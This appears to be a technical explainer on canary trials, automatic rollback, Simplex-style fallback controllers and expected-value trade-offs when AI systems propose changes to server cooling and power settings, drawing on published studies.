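When a planned rollback is too slow, operators can start further from the limit, make a smaller change, or install faster sensors. If none of these leaves enough time, they shouldn't run the trial on equipment whose loss would be unacceptable.

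### Reverting without outside help

The safest rollback starts by itself when nobody confirms that all is well. Network engineers use this method when they change a distant router, because a bad setting can cut the connection they would need to correct it. On each server in the constructed fleet, it could work like this:

1. A small controller on the server reads the current settings and stores them.
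2. It starts a three-minute timer and applies the proposal.
3. Every minute, the trial software checks the server's condition and, if all is well, sends a confirmation that restarts the timer.
4. If the timer runs out, the controller writes the stored settings back.

The timer has to satisfy the timing condition too. If confirmations stop just as the air begins to warm, the server reverts after three minutes and the air takes another two to respond, which again uses five of the six minutes available. A ten-minute timer would revert the server too late. A very short timer, however, causes needless rollbacks. If each confirmation has an independent 1% chance of being lost, three in a row are lost about once in a million times. In a 14-day trial on 100 servers, that would cause about two needless rollbacks.

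The stored settings must be the ones each server had before the trial. Suppose six of the 100 canary servers had their fan minimum at 50% because of poor airflow. A rollback program that writes 45% to every server would leave those six with less cooling than they had before. Zeng and Yang list this fault in their own scripts, which restored fixed values, and plan to restore each setting's saved original value instead.

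In their laptop study, operators also had to improvise a rollback. An AI-assisted command meant to remove one program from the Windows startup list deleted the whole list. A check after the command revealed the damage, and the operators rebuilt entries for the security, audio and anti-cheat software from an earlier listing. They now recommend saving a complete copy first and checking neighbouring settings as well as the one that was supposed to change.

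Reverting a change should not depend on the AI system or its network. In *IteRate*, Lynch, Liu and colleagues (2026) let AI agents write the programs that choose transmission speeds for 58 Wi-Fi devices on a university campus. The agent that plans the research can't change a device directly. A management program on each device logs configuration changes and reverses them when the program shuts down or the session ends, unless someone has chosen to keep them.

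Local reversal is especially useful there because the central server reaches the devices over the campus Wi-Fi, so an experiment that disturbs the network could also block a remote command to stop it. But the log is held in memory, so in a hardware trial it would be wise to keep a second copy that survives a power cut.

Timeouts can also make command approval safer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that check a proposed sequence of commands while the machine runs. If the check doesn't finish in time, the machine follows a stored safe sequence.

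### Switching controllers smoothly

A fixed fan minimum has no memory, but many controllers do. A common type sets a valve's opening $u$ from the present error $e$ and a running total $I$ that grows while the error persists:

$$u=K\,e+I.$$

Suppose an AI-written rule has been holding the constructed plant's cooling valve 60% open. The water is 2 °C too warm, so $e$ is 2, and $K$ is 5 percentage points per degree. The old controller last ran two weeks ago, when its running total was 20. If the operators restore that value, the valve drops at once to $5\times2+20=30\%$ open, which cuts the flow of cold water just when the plant needs more.

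In a bumpless transfer, the operators match the old controller's internal state to the present position of the equipment before they switch. Here they set

$$I=60-5\times2=50,$$

so the valve starts at 60% and moves gradually from there. The settings should therefore come from the saved snapshot, but the running total should come from the plant's present condition.

Leaving the old controller running in the background can cause the opposite problem. It measures an error that it can't correct, and its running total of that error grows until the controller would open the valve fully at the moment of the switch. Software can prevent this by continually updating the total to match the real valve position.

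In an emergency, equipment may need a sudden change. Fans can usually go straight to full speed, but moving a valve suddenly can cause a pressure surge that trips a pump. Engineers should therefore decide in advance which equipment may change settings abruptly.

Repeated switching is another danger. Suppose a control rule slows the fans whenever the inlet air falls to 25 °C and restores their old speed at 27 °C. If the air warms and cools by 0.5 °C a minute, the fans go through a full cycle every eight minutes, or 180 a day. If the rule must keep the old speed for at least an hour after restoring it, the number falls to about 22.

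The minimum time should delay the return to the proposal but not the rollback. A stopped canary trial should never restart by itself, even after an hour.

### Fallback controllers since Simplex

The incumbent's 45% fan minimum may not be enough to cool a server that is already overheating, so a trial also needs a fallback controller.

The best-known design for safe rollback is the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to upgrade industrial systems safely even when the new software contains errors. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated it on a machine that deposits thin films on semiconductors. A canary trial serves much the same purpose, since it also tries a new way of controlling equipment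 that has to keep running.

Simplex normally runs equipment with a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe. A monitor switches to a simple, trusted controller when the equipment approaches a dangerous state. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, describes Simplex as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the trusted controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it doesn't have to do the same job. In the constructed fleet, the fallback could simply run the fans at 80% and cap each server at 550 watts. This would waste fan power and slow the work, but engineers could test it thoroughly.

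The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) used a pendulum to test a way of finding when to switch in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. A motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a freely swinging pole at its end upright. A small neural network, trained in simulation, normally controls the motor.

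The pendulum's state $\mathbf{x}$ consists of two angles and two speeds. From a model of the pendulum, the engineers calculated a matrix $P$ such that the trusted controller should be able to recover from any state with

$$\mathbf{x}^{\mathsf T}P\,\mathbf{x}<1.$$

The left side is an index of instability. The monitor switches to the trusted controller when the index reaches 1 and returns to the neural network only when it falls below 0.1. The wide gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching. In one test, the engineers gave the pendulum a strong push. The neural network moved it towards instability, the trusted controller brought it back, and the network then resumed control.

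The monitor also checks that fresh commands are arriving from the network, because the timing is tight. The pendulum needs a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest complete cycle in 10,000 measurements took 3.976 milliseconds.

For full protection, the monitor should predict the next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this but left out the prediction because computing time was short and they had set a cautious limit. They report that the problem never occurred in their tests.

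They also tested a small rover in a corridor, where the trusted software uses a laser scanner to measure the distance to obstacles. As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, the software limits its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and finally stops it. A person has to acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again. A canary should also require a person to acknowledge a stop before the AI-proposed change can run again.

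When the engineers drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres a second, it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the software ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan. In a simulated attack that doubled the speeds the neural network could request, the software limited the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor.

Each machine ran the learned and the trusted software on a single chip. A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated parts, kept them separate, so a fault or an attack on the learned side could not directly change the trusted side. Both sides would still fail if the chip broke. Three of the paper's authors have jobs, shares or board seats at the company that makes the hypervisor. The tests show that the switch works, but they are too few to give a failure rate.

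A fallback controller can also fail because the equipment has changed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design may no longer work after a physical failure. For example, if one of a server's four fans breaks, the remaining three may not cool the server at the speed engineers tested with all four.

It therefore makes sense to have more than one level of fallback. The example servers could first return to the incumbent, then set their fans to 80% and cap power at 550 watts if they keep warming, and shut down as a last resort.

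### Microsoft's SOL and its overclocking tests

The best evidence on individual safeguards for AI-controlled server settings comes from Microsoft. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework for small learning programs that run on each server in a cloud and adjust its hardware. One of these programs, SmartOverclock, decides every second whether to run the processor faster than its nominal speed. Overclocking speeds up some work, but it uses much more power and can shorten the hardware's life.

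SOL separates each program into two loops. The model loop collects data, learns, and makes predictions, while the actuator loop changes the hardware. Each prediction has an expiry time. If no valid prediction arrives within five seconds, the actuator loop returns the processor to its nominal speed.

SOL also discards impossible sensor readings. It compares the model's recent results with those expected at the nominal speed, and blocks the model's predictions if those predictions are performing poorly. The actuator checks directly whether the current work can benefit from overclocking.

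The researchers tested the safeguards by creating a fault and running the program with and without the relevant protection.

| Safeguard | Fault or condition | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data check | 5% of readings are impossible | Performance falls by 17% | No loss of performance |
| Model check | The model always picks the top speed for work limited by the disk | Power rises by 268% | Power rises by 18% |
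| Expiry of predictions | The model stalls for 30 seconds as work stops | Power rises by 36% | Power rises by 3% |
| Actuator check | The server is idle for long periods | The program keeps trying higher speeds | Overclocking stops until work resumes |

Even after SOL blocks a bad model, SmartOverclock keeps trying random speeds 10% of the time so that the model can recover. This exploration probably explains part of the remaining 18% increase in power. After a canary rollback, exploration should stop as well.

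Tests of another program, SmartMemory, showed why it helps to check the model as well as its results. SmartMemory moves rarely used data to slower memory and has a target for how often the server reads from that memory. On deliberately difficult work, it met the target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with all of them. When only the actuator check was active, repairing one long failure took several minutes. The model check avoided that failure by rejecting the bad predictions before they took effect.

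Each program also needs a clean-up function that site engineers can call at any time, even if the program has crashed. The engineers don't have to know how the program works, and calling the function twice does no harm. For SmartOverclock, the function stops the program and restores the nominal speed. For SmartMemory, it moves data back to fast memory until that memory is full, so the rollback may be incomplete if something else has taken the space.

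These safeguards don't require much code. The SOL version of a third program, which lends out idle processor cores, has 1,990 lines, compared with 1,900 in an earlier version.

Wang and colleagues ran the tests on one server, using faults they had chosen, so the results provide little evidence about unforeseen faults. They also did not measure wear, only power and performance.

Systems published since then separate learning from control more strictly. SOL's two loops are parts of one program, so a crash can stop both until someone calls the clean-up function. GridPilot runs its emergency response as a separate program on a reserved core, and Nesti and colleagues put the trusted software in its own isolated part of the machine. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce unnecessary fallbacks by letting the safe controller send some information to the complex one. The public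 tests are still small and don't give a failure rate for automatic rollback across thousands of servers.

### After a rollback

Once the equipment is safe, the operators should record why the trial ended, because the cause determines what may happen next. They should also set a hold period, during which neither the proposal nor a close variant may run. The periods below are invented for illustration.

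| Cause | Typical evidence | Required before another trial | Hold period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | The canary overheats and the comparison group doesn't | An explanation, and tighter limits if needed | Until a named engineer ends it |
| No benefit | The whole interval for the saving is below 1% | A substantially different proposal | 30 days for similar settings |
| Faulty data | Sensors fail, or servers never applied the setting | Repairs, then a week with the incumbent on both groups | 7 days |
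| Interrupted trial | An outside power cut affects both groups | Stable conditions | 2 days |

The two-day minimum gives slow parts of the building, such as concrete floors, time to return to normal. After a change causes harm, the hold should cover a range of settings. Otherwise, if a 35% fan minimum overheated the servers, the AI system could submit 36% the next morning.

If the cause of a failure is unclear, operators should treat the failure as harm from the change. The laptop in the *Spike-Killer* study crashed while Zeng and Yang were testing a measurement tool. They couldn't prove that the tool was responsible, but they stopped using that family of tools.

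Every resubmission needs a complete new trial, even if the proposal is unchanged and the first trial stopped for a reason unrelated to the proposal. Data from before and after an interruption may come from different conditions, and combining them lets people choose which data to keep.

People will be tempted to call a disappointing trial "interrupted" so they can restart it. Allowing one restart after a poor result raises a useless proposal's chance of promotion from 2.5% to 4.9%. Someone who hasn't seen the energy results should therefore classify the cause of any interruption. A shutdown of canary servers should count as harm unless separate evidence, such as a record from the power company, shows that something other than the proposed change caused it.

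Servers that overheated may no longer resemble the others. Before using these servers in another trial, the operators should inspect them and compare them with ordinary servers while both groups run the incumbent.

### Rehearsing the rollback

Operators should rehearse the rollback before the trial, because until it is tested they can only predict that it will work. They should try it first on one server and then on the whole canary, using the same commands they would use in an emergency. They should also switch off the AI system, disconnect its network, and stop the trial software in the middle of a change. In each case, the servers should return to their old settings without help.

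Even if the command succeeds, the rehearsal should pass only after the operators have read the settings back from every server and confirmed that the fans have sped up and the temperature has begun to fall. They should also record how long each stage takes at full load, when heat builds up fastest.

In the warming-air example, the operators allowed 60 seconds for the command. Suppose it usually takes 50 seconds, but takes 110 in one of ten rehearsals. With the slow command, the whole rollback takes 5 minutes and 50 seconds, leaving only 10 seconds to spare. The operators should find the cause of the delay or start the trial in cooler air.

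Rehearsals on a small canary can't rule out rare failures. If all 100 servers revert correctly, the true share that would fail could still be almost 3% at 95% confidence. After full promotion, that would be about 290 servers. The operators should repeat the rehearsal at each stage of promotion and after any software update that touches the revert path. Servers that still fail to revert need protection that works without a command, such as fans that go to full speed when they lose their control signal.

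## Whether the canary trial is worth its cost

Even a correctly run canary trial delays the benefit of good changes, and noisy measurements lead operators to reject some of them. Operators can estimate this delay and lost benefit before a trial and compare them with the harm the trial is likely to prevent.

### The expected-value calculation

In this constructed example, an AI system's proposal would stay in use for 100 days. With probability 0.7 it is good and gains 100 units a day. With probability 0.3 it is bad and loses $L$ units a day. One unit can stand for one kilowatt saved for a day, so the good change is worth the same as the 100-kilowatt saving predicted for the constructed fleet. If operators release a bad change everywhere, they notice and remove it after 10 days. The expected value of releasing without a canary is

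$$0.7\times100\times100-0.3\times10\times L=7{,}000-3L.$$

The canary covers 5% of the fleet for 5 days, then passes 80% of good changes and 5% of bad ones. Operators don't retry rejected changes.

A good change earns $0.05\times5\times100=25$ units during the trial. If it passes, it earns 100 units a day for the remaining 95 days, or 9,500. Its average value is therefore $25+0.8\times9{,}500=7{,}625$. A bad change loses $0.25L$ during the trial. One in 20 gets through and loses another $10L$, which adds $0.5L$ on average. The expected value with a canary is

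$$0.7\times7{,}625-0.3\times0.75L=5{,}337.5-0.225L.$$

| Daily loss from a bad change, $L$ | Direct release | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6,100 | 5,270 |
| 600 | 5,200 | about 5,200 |
| 3,000 | −2,000 | about 4,660 |

The two values are equal when $2.775L=1{,}662.5$, so the break-even is near $L=600$. Below it the canary costs more than it saves.

Of the 1,662.5 units of expected gain lost to the canary trial, 1,330 come from good changes that fail the trial and 332.5 come from delay. Raising the pass rate for good changes could therefore recover much more of that gain than finishing a few days sooner.

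The break-even loss also depends on the share $p$ of the AI system's proposals that are good, and is about $257\,p/(1-p)$ units a day. If 95% are good, a bad proposal would have to lose about 4,900 units a day to justify the canary, but if only 10% are good, about 29 units a day is enough. Operators should estimate $p$ from the results of earlier trials.

The break-even depends just as much on the 10 days that operators need to find a bad change. It rises to about 7,900 if ordinary monitoring finds the change within a day, and falls to 58 if nobody ever notices. A 2% rise in energy use is easy to miss without a comparison group, so a mild harm can justify a canary if it would otherwise continue for months.

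At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the break-even of 600 units is $1,440 a day. A bad setting would have to raise the constructed fleet's energy use by 12% to waste that much electricity. But a setting that ruined one $10,000 server a week would cost about the same.

A canary would probably miss that damage, because the chance of observing even one such loss in a 5-day trial on 500 servers is about 4%. Unless a guardrail reveals the danger, the operators will get almost no protection from running the canary.

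### A test in which the canary lowered the score

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of a canary for prediction models. These models become less accurate as the world changes, so operators retrain them on newer data, but the retrained version is sometimes worse. The researchers replayed 13 data streams. Eight were unmodified real data, including electricity, weather and airline records, and five were real data with known changes or faults added. They compared their full policy, which can retrain, raise an alert or roll back, with six baselines.

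Each policy earned a point for every correct prediction and lost points for every retraining, alert and rollback. The researchers measured the retraining penalty in wrong predictions, so a penalty of 1 was equivalent to one mistake.

The canary had two stages. A new model first received 20% of the cases until 300 of them had known outcomes. It then received all the cases until another 600 had known outcomes, while the old model made predictions in the background for comparison. If the new model fell behind by more than a set margin, the old one replaced it. To be promoted, the new model also had to show a modest lead on the cases where exactly one of the two was right.

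The cleanest comparison adds only the canary to a baseline that retrained whenever a detector signalled a change and used the new model at once. With a retraining penalty of 1, the canary lowered the score on 11 of 13 streams, by between 0.8% and 13%. It raised the score slightly on the weather stream and made no difference on the poker-hand stream, where no retraining took place. On the two forest-cover streams, it rejected about 57 new models per run, many of which would have raised the score. It also did not reliably prevent large drops in accuracy, since the largest drop was smaller with the canary on only six streams.

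In a follow-up, Sadeghian and colleagues switched off the canary in their full policy. The score rose on 11 of 13 streams, fell on one and stayed the same on one. The test also removed rollback, because every rollback in the policy starts from a canary stage. The policy also retrained more often without the canary, 99 times per run instead of about 60 on the forest-cover streams.

The advantage of skipping the canary shrinks as retraining becomes expensive. The researchers ranked six policies on each stream and averaged the ranks, with 1 as the best:

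| Price of one retraining, in wrong predictions | Immediate release | Immediate release plus canary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 3.38 |
| 100 | 2.69 | 3.31 |
| 200 | 3.15 | 2.69 |

At a price of 200, the policy with the canary had the best average rank of the six policies, although the differences could be due to chance. On four streams, the full policy beat all three of immediate release, scheduled retraining and doing nothing, but only within limited price ranges, the widest from 162 to 1,984. Frequent retraining was better below these ranges, and leaving the old model alone was better above them.

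The canary rejected so many useful models partly because it was small. The researchers calculated that 600 cases are enough to detect a lead of 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on how often the models disagree, but detecting a one-point lead takes thousands of cases. When the evidence fell between the rollback margin and the promotion threshold, the old model stayed in place.

The result is credible partly because it contradicted the researchers' prediction that their full policy would win everywhere. But "11 of 13" overstates the evidence, since 12 of the streams come from only five original datasets. The canary was also simulated. The researchers never ran a planned test of its value for each release, because they had no rule for releases near the end of a stream.

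### How far the result applies to hardware

The study corresponds to a low $L$ in the expected-value calculation, because a wrong prediction lost one point whichever model made it and damaged nothing. With $L=100$ in the constructed example, direct release is worth 6,700 and the canary about 5,315, so the calculation would predict a loss from adding the canary. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that the ranking of policies may change when some errors do more harm than others.

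Their old models were also getting worse, which is why the policies retrained them. Rejecting an update meant keeping a model that already made too many mistakes. In a server fleet, by contrast, the current setting usually works about as well this month as last, so wrongly rejecting a proposal only means missing the saving it would have brought.

A low $L$ does not fully explain the canary's poor results, because it also failed to help where it should have been most useful. When the researchers corrupted one stream in a way that spoiled retrained models but passed their data checks, adding the canary to immediate release lowered the score by 2.4%. A canary can stop bad changes and still reduce the overall score if it stops too many good ones.

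Time was another obstacle. One complete cycle of the full policy, from a change in the data to promotion, took about 6,400 cases, but in the electricity stream the detector found a new change about every 1,700 cases. Hardware operators can run into the same problem. If an AI system tunes power caps to a workload that changes every week, the results of a 14-day trial will describe conditions that no longer exist. Operators could instead test the rule that chooses the caps, which stays the same from week to week.

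The study is therefore decent evidence about changes that are easy to make and that operators can undo completely, such as moving a power cap within a range the fleet has already used. It provides very little evidence about slowing fans or using warmer cooling water, because none of its prediction models could cause anything to overheat.

### What real gates have recorded

The pass rates of 80% and 5% are guesses, and published measurements are scarce. Some of the best for software come from Microsoft. *Gandalf* (2020) describes the service that monitors updates to the Azure cloud and blocks those it flags as unsafe. Over more than 18 months of operation, its precision (the share of blocked updates that were in fact unsafe) was 92.4% for one class of updates and 94.9% for another. Its recall (the share of unsafe updates that it blocked) was 100% for the first class and 99.8% for the second.

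Suppose 100 of 1,000 updates are bad and the service stops them all. A precision of 92.4% means it also stops about 8 of the 900 good ones, which is under 1%. That is far better than losing 20%, but the service only checks for faults, while a hardware canary must also show a saving. The 100% recall is based on there having been no high-impact outages, so it may not count milder faults.

CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* reports that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad software releases at the company in the third quarter of 2025. Without a count of good releases blocked by mistake, we can't tell from this figure whether the canaries were worth their cost.

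Databases offer a closer comparison for tuning. Microsoft says that automatic tuning in Azure SQL Database promptly reverts changes that bring no improvement, as well as those that do harm. About 11% of the indexes (lookup structures) that the service created automatically had to be reverted because queries ran slower. At that rate of harm, $p$ could be at most 0.89.

A gate can also limit the worst outcome on one measure while letting another get worse. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (2022) describes a system that changes how large data-processing jobs run and checks each change first. Among 70 jobs, the worst increase in computing time was 15%, compared with 100% in the team's earlier work, which made random changes without checking them. But 20% of the jobs took longer to finish, one by about 45%, because the check concentrated on computing time.

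Mobile networks offer the closest physical example, since engineers there adjust transmitter power and antenna angles. *CIPAT* (Patel, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports thousands of attempted changes a week in mid-sized North American cities. Engineers try a change on part of the network, assess it for five to seven days, and then extend or reverse it. The paper doesn't report how many changes they reverse. At one operator, engineers reviewed about 55,000 cases in which an automatic recommendation differed from the current setting. They accepted 28% of the recommendations, rejected 6%, and could not judge the rest, often because only a trial would show whether the change helped.

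*FlashVector* (2026) describes an AI agent that tunes servers running AI models, but it doesn't report how often the agent's changes were promoted or rolled back. The agent adjusts the servers' software and settings, including how many copies of a model share one graphics processor. It proposes a setting only if the gain exceeds the measurement noise, tests its choice on copied production traffic, and records whether the canary passed. The paper lists four models tuned this way. For fans, power caps and cooling plants, there still seems to be no public record of how many AI-written proposals passed, failed, or were failed by mistake.

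In the constructed example, the canary would reject about 42 of 100 proposals, and 14 of those 42 would be good. Operators can estimate how many of their own rejected proposals are good by drawing 20 at random, leaving out any that caused harm, and testing them again in a larger trial. The ordinary record can't show this, because nobody learns what a rejected change would have done.

### Skip, shorten, enlarge or refuse

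The table adds two alternatives to the constructed example. The one-day check covers 5% of the fleet and rolls back only on clear signs of harm. It passes 98% of good changes and 20% of bad ones. The larger canary covers 8.75% of the fleet for 5 days, which raises the pass rate for good changes from 80% to 95% and leaves the pass rate for bad changes at 5%.

| Choice | $L=300$ | $L=3{,}000$ | $L=30{,}000$ |
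|---|---|---|---|
| Direct release | 6,100 | −2,000 | −83,000 |
| One-day check | 6,610 | 4,950 | −11,660 |
| Original canary | 5,270 | 4,660 | −1,410 |
| Larger canary | 6,260 | 5,500 | −2,090 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original canary is never the best choice here. Operators of a real fleet should check whether a different trial would be better than both that canary and no canary before choosing between the two.

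Skipping the canary is reasonable when a bad change would do little harm, operators can reverse it completely, and ordinary monitoring will find it soon. Zhu and colleagues at Microsoft follow a similar rule for their data-processing machines, reserving live experiments for changes whose effects their models can't predict, such as a new processor feature. In the constructed fleet, going back to a cap that every server used last month could qualify for skipping the canary. Operators should list the exempt kinds of change in advance, since otherwise every urgent proposal will seem to deserve an exemption. They can still release an exempt change in stages.

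**Shortening the trial** suits harm that is large and quick to appear, such as chips that overheat within minutes. The one-day check keeps nearly all the good changes because changes can pass without proof of a gain. It is a poor choice when harm is slow to appear. If the room takes three days to warm up and the check passes half the bad changes instead of 20%, its value at $L=3{,}000$ falls from 4,950 to about 2,250. It will also pass changes that have no effect, so operators who use it need to measure the saving later, on the servers already switched.

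**Enlarging the canary** is right when the trial is safe but rejects too many good changes. In the example, adding 75% more servers to each group lowers the break-even from 600 to 240. The gain disappears when the extra servers face a serious risk, so at $L=30{,}000$ the original canary loses less than the larger one. More servers also can't help if the trial takes place in unusual conditions, because a precise measurement of one short period can still be a poor guide to the next. Sadeghian and colleagues made their canary's accuracy estimate 2.3 times more precise by choosing the cases more evenly, but this brought no clear improvement on the electricity stream.

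**Refusing the proposal** is right when even a canary has a negative expected value. For the original canary, that happens above about 23,700 units a day. It can also happen when the possible gain is tiny. A proposal that would gain 5 units a day is worth at most 267 units after the canary, so a trial that costs $1,200 in engineering time (equivalent to 500 units) would cost more than the proposal could be worth.

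This second reason will become more common as AI systems produce proposals faster than anyone can test them. *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server* (2026) found that validating the database indexes a language model recommended often took significantly more resources than generating the recommendations, largely because validation required building the indexes first.

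Patel and colleagues propose a filter for this situation. It learns from 20 months of records how a setting affects intermediate quantities such as signal strength, and how those affect users' data speeds. Because the records leave out storms and sports events, it predicts only whether each quantity will rise or fall. Its accuracy reached 86% on past changes. If a filter were right about 86% of both good and bad proposals, the share of good proposals among those it let through would rise from 70% to 93%, but operators would lose 14% of the good ones before any trial. Like a simulation, such a filter can help operators choose which proposals to try, but it can't justify promoting one.

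A certain loss of 1,000 units also has the same expected value as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million. A company with 10,000 servers can treat the two as equal when risking one server, but a company with only one cooling plant can't do so when risking the plant, because it may not survive the bad outcome long enough for its losses to average out. If a proposal could destroy such equipment and no fallback controller could act in time, the operators should refuse it regardless of the expected value.
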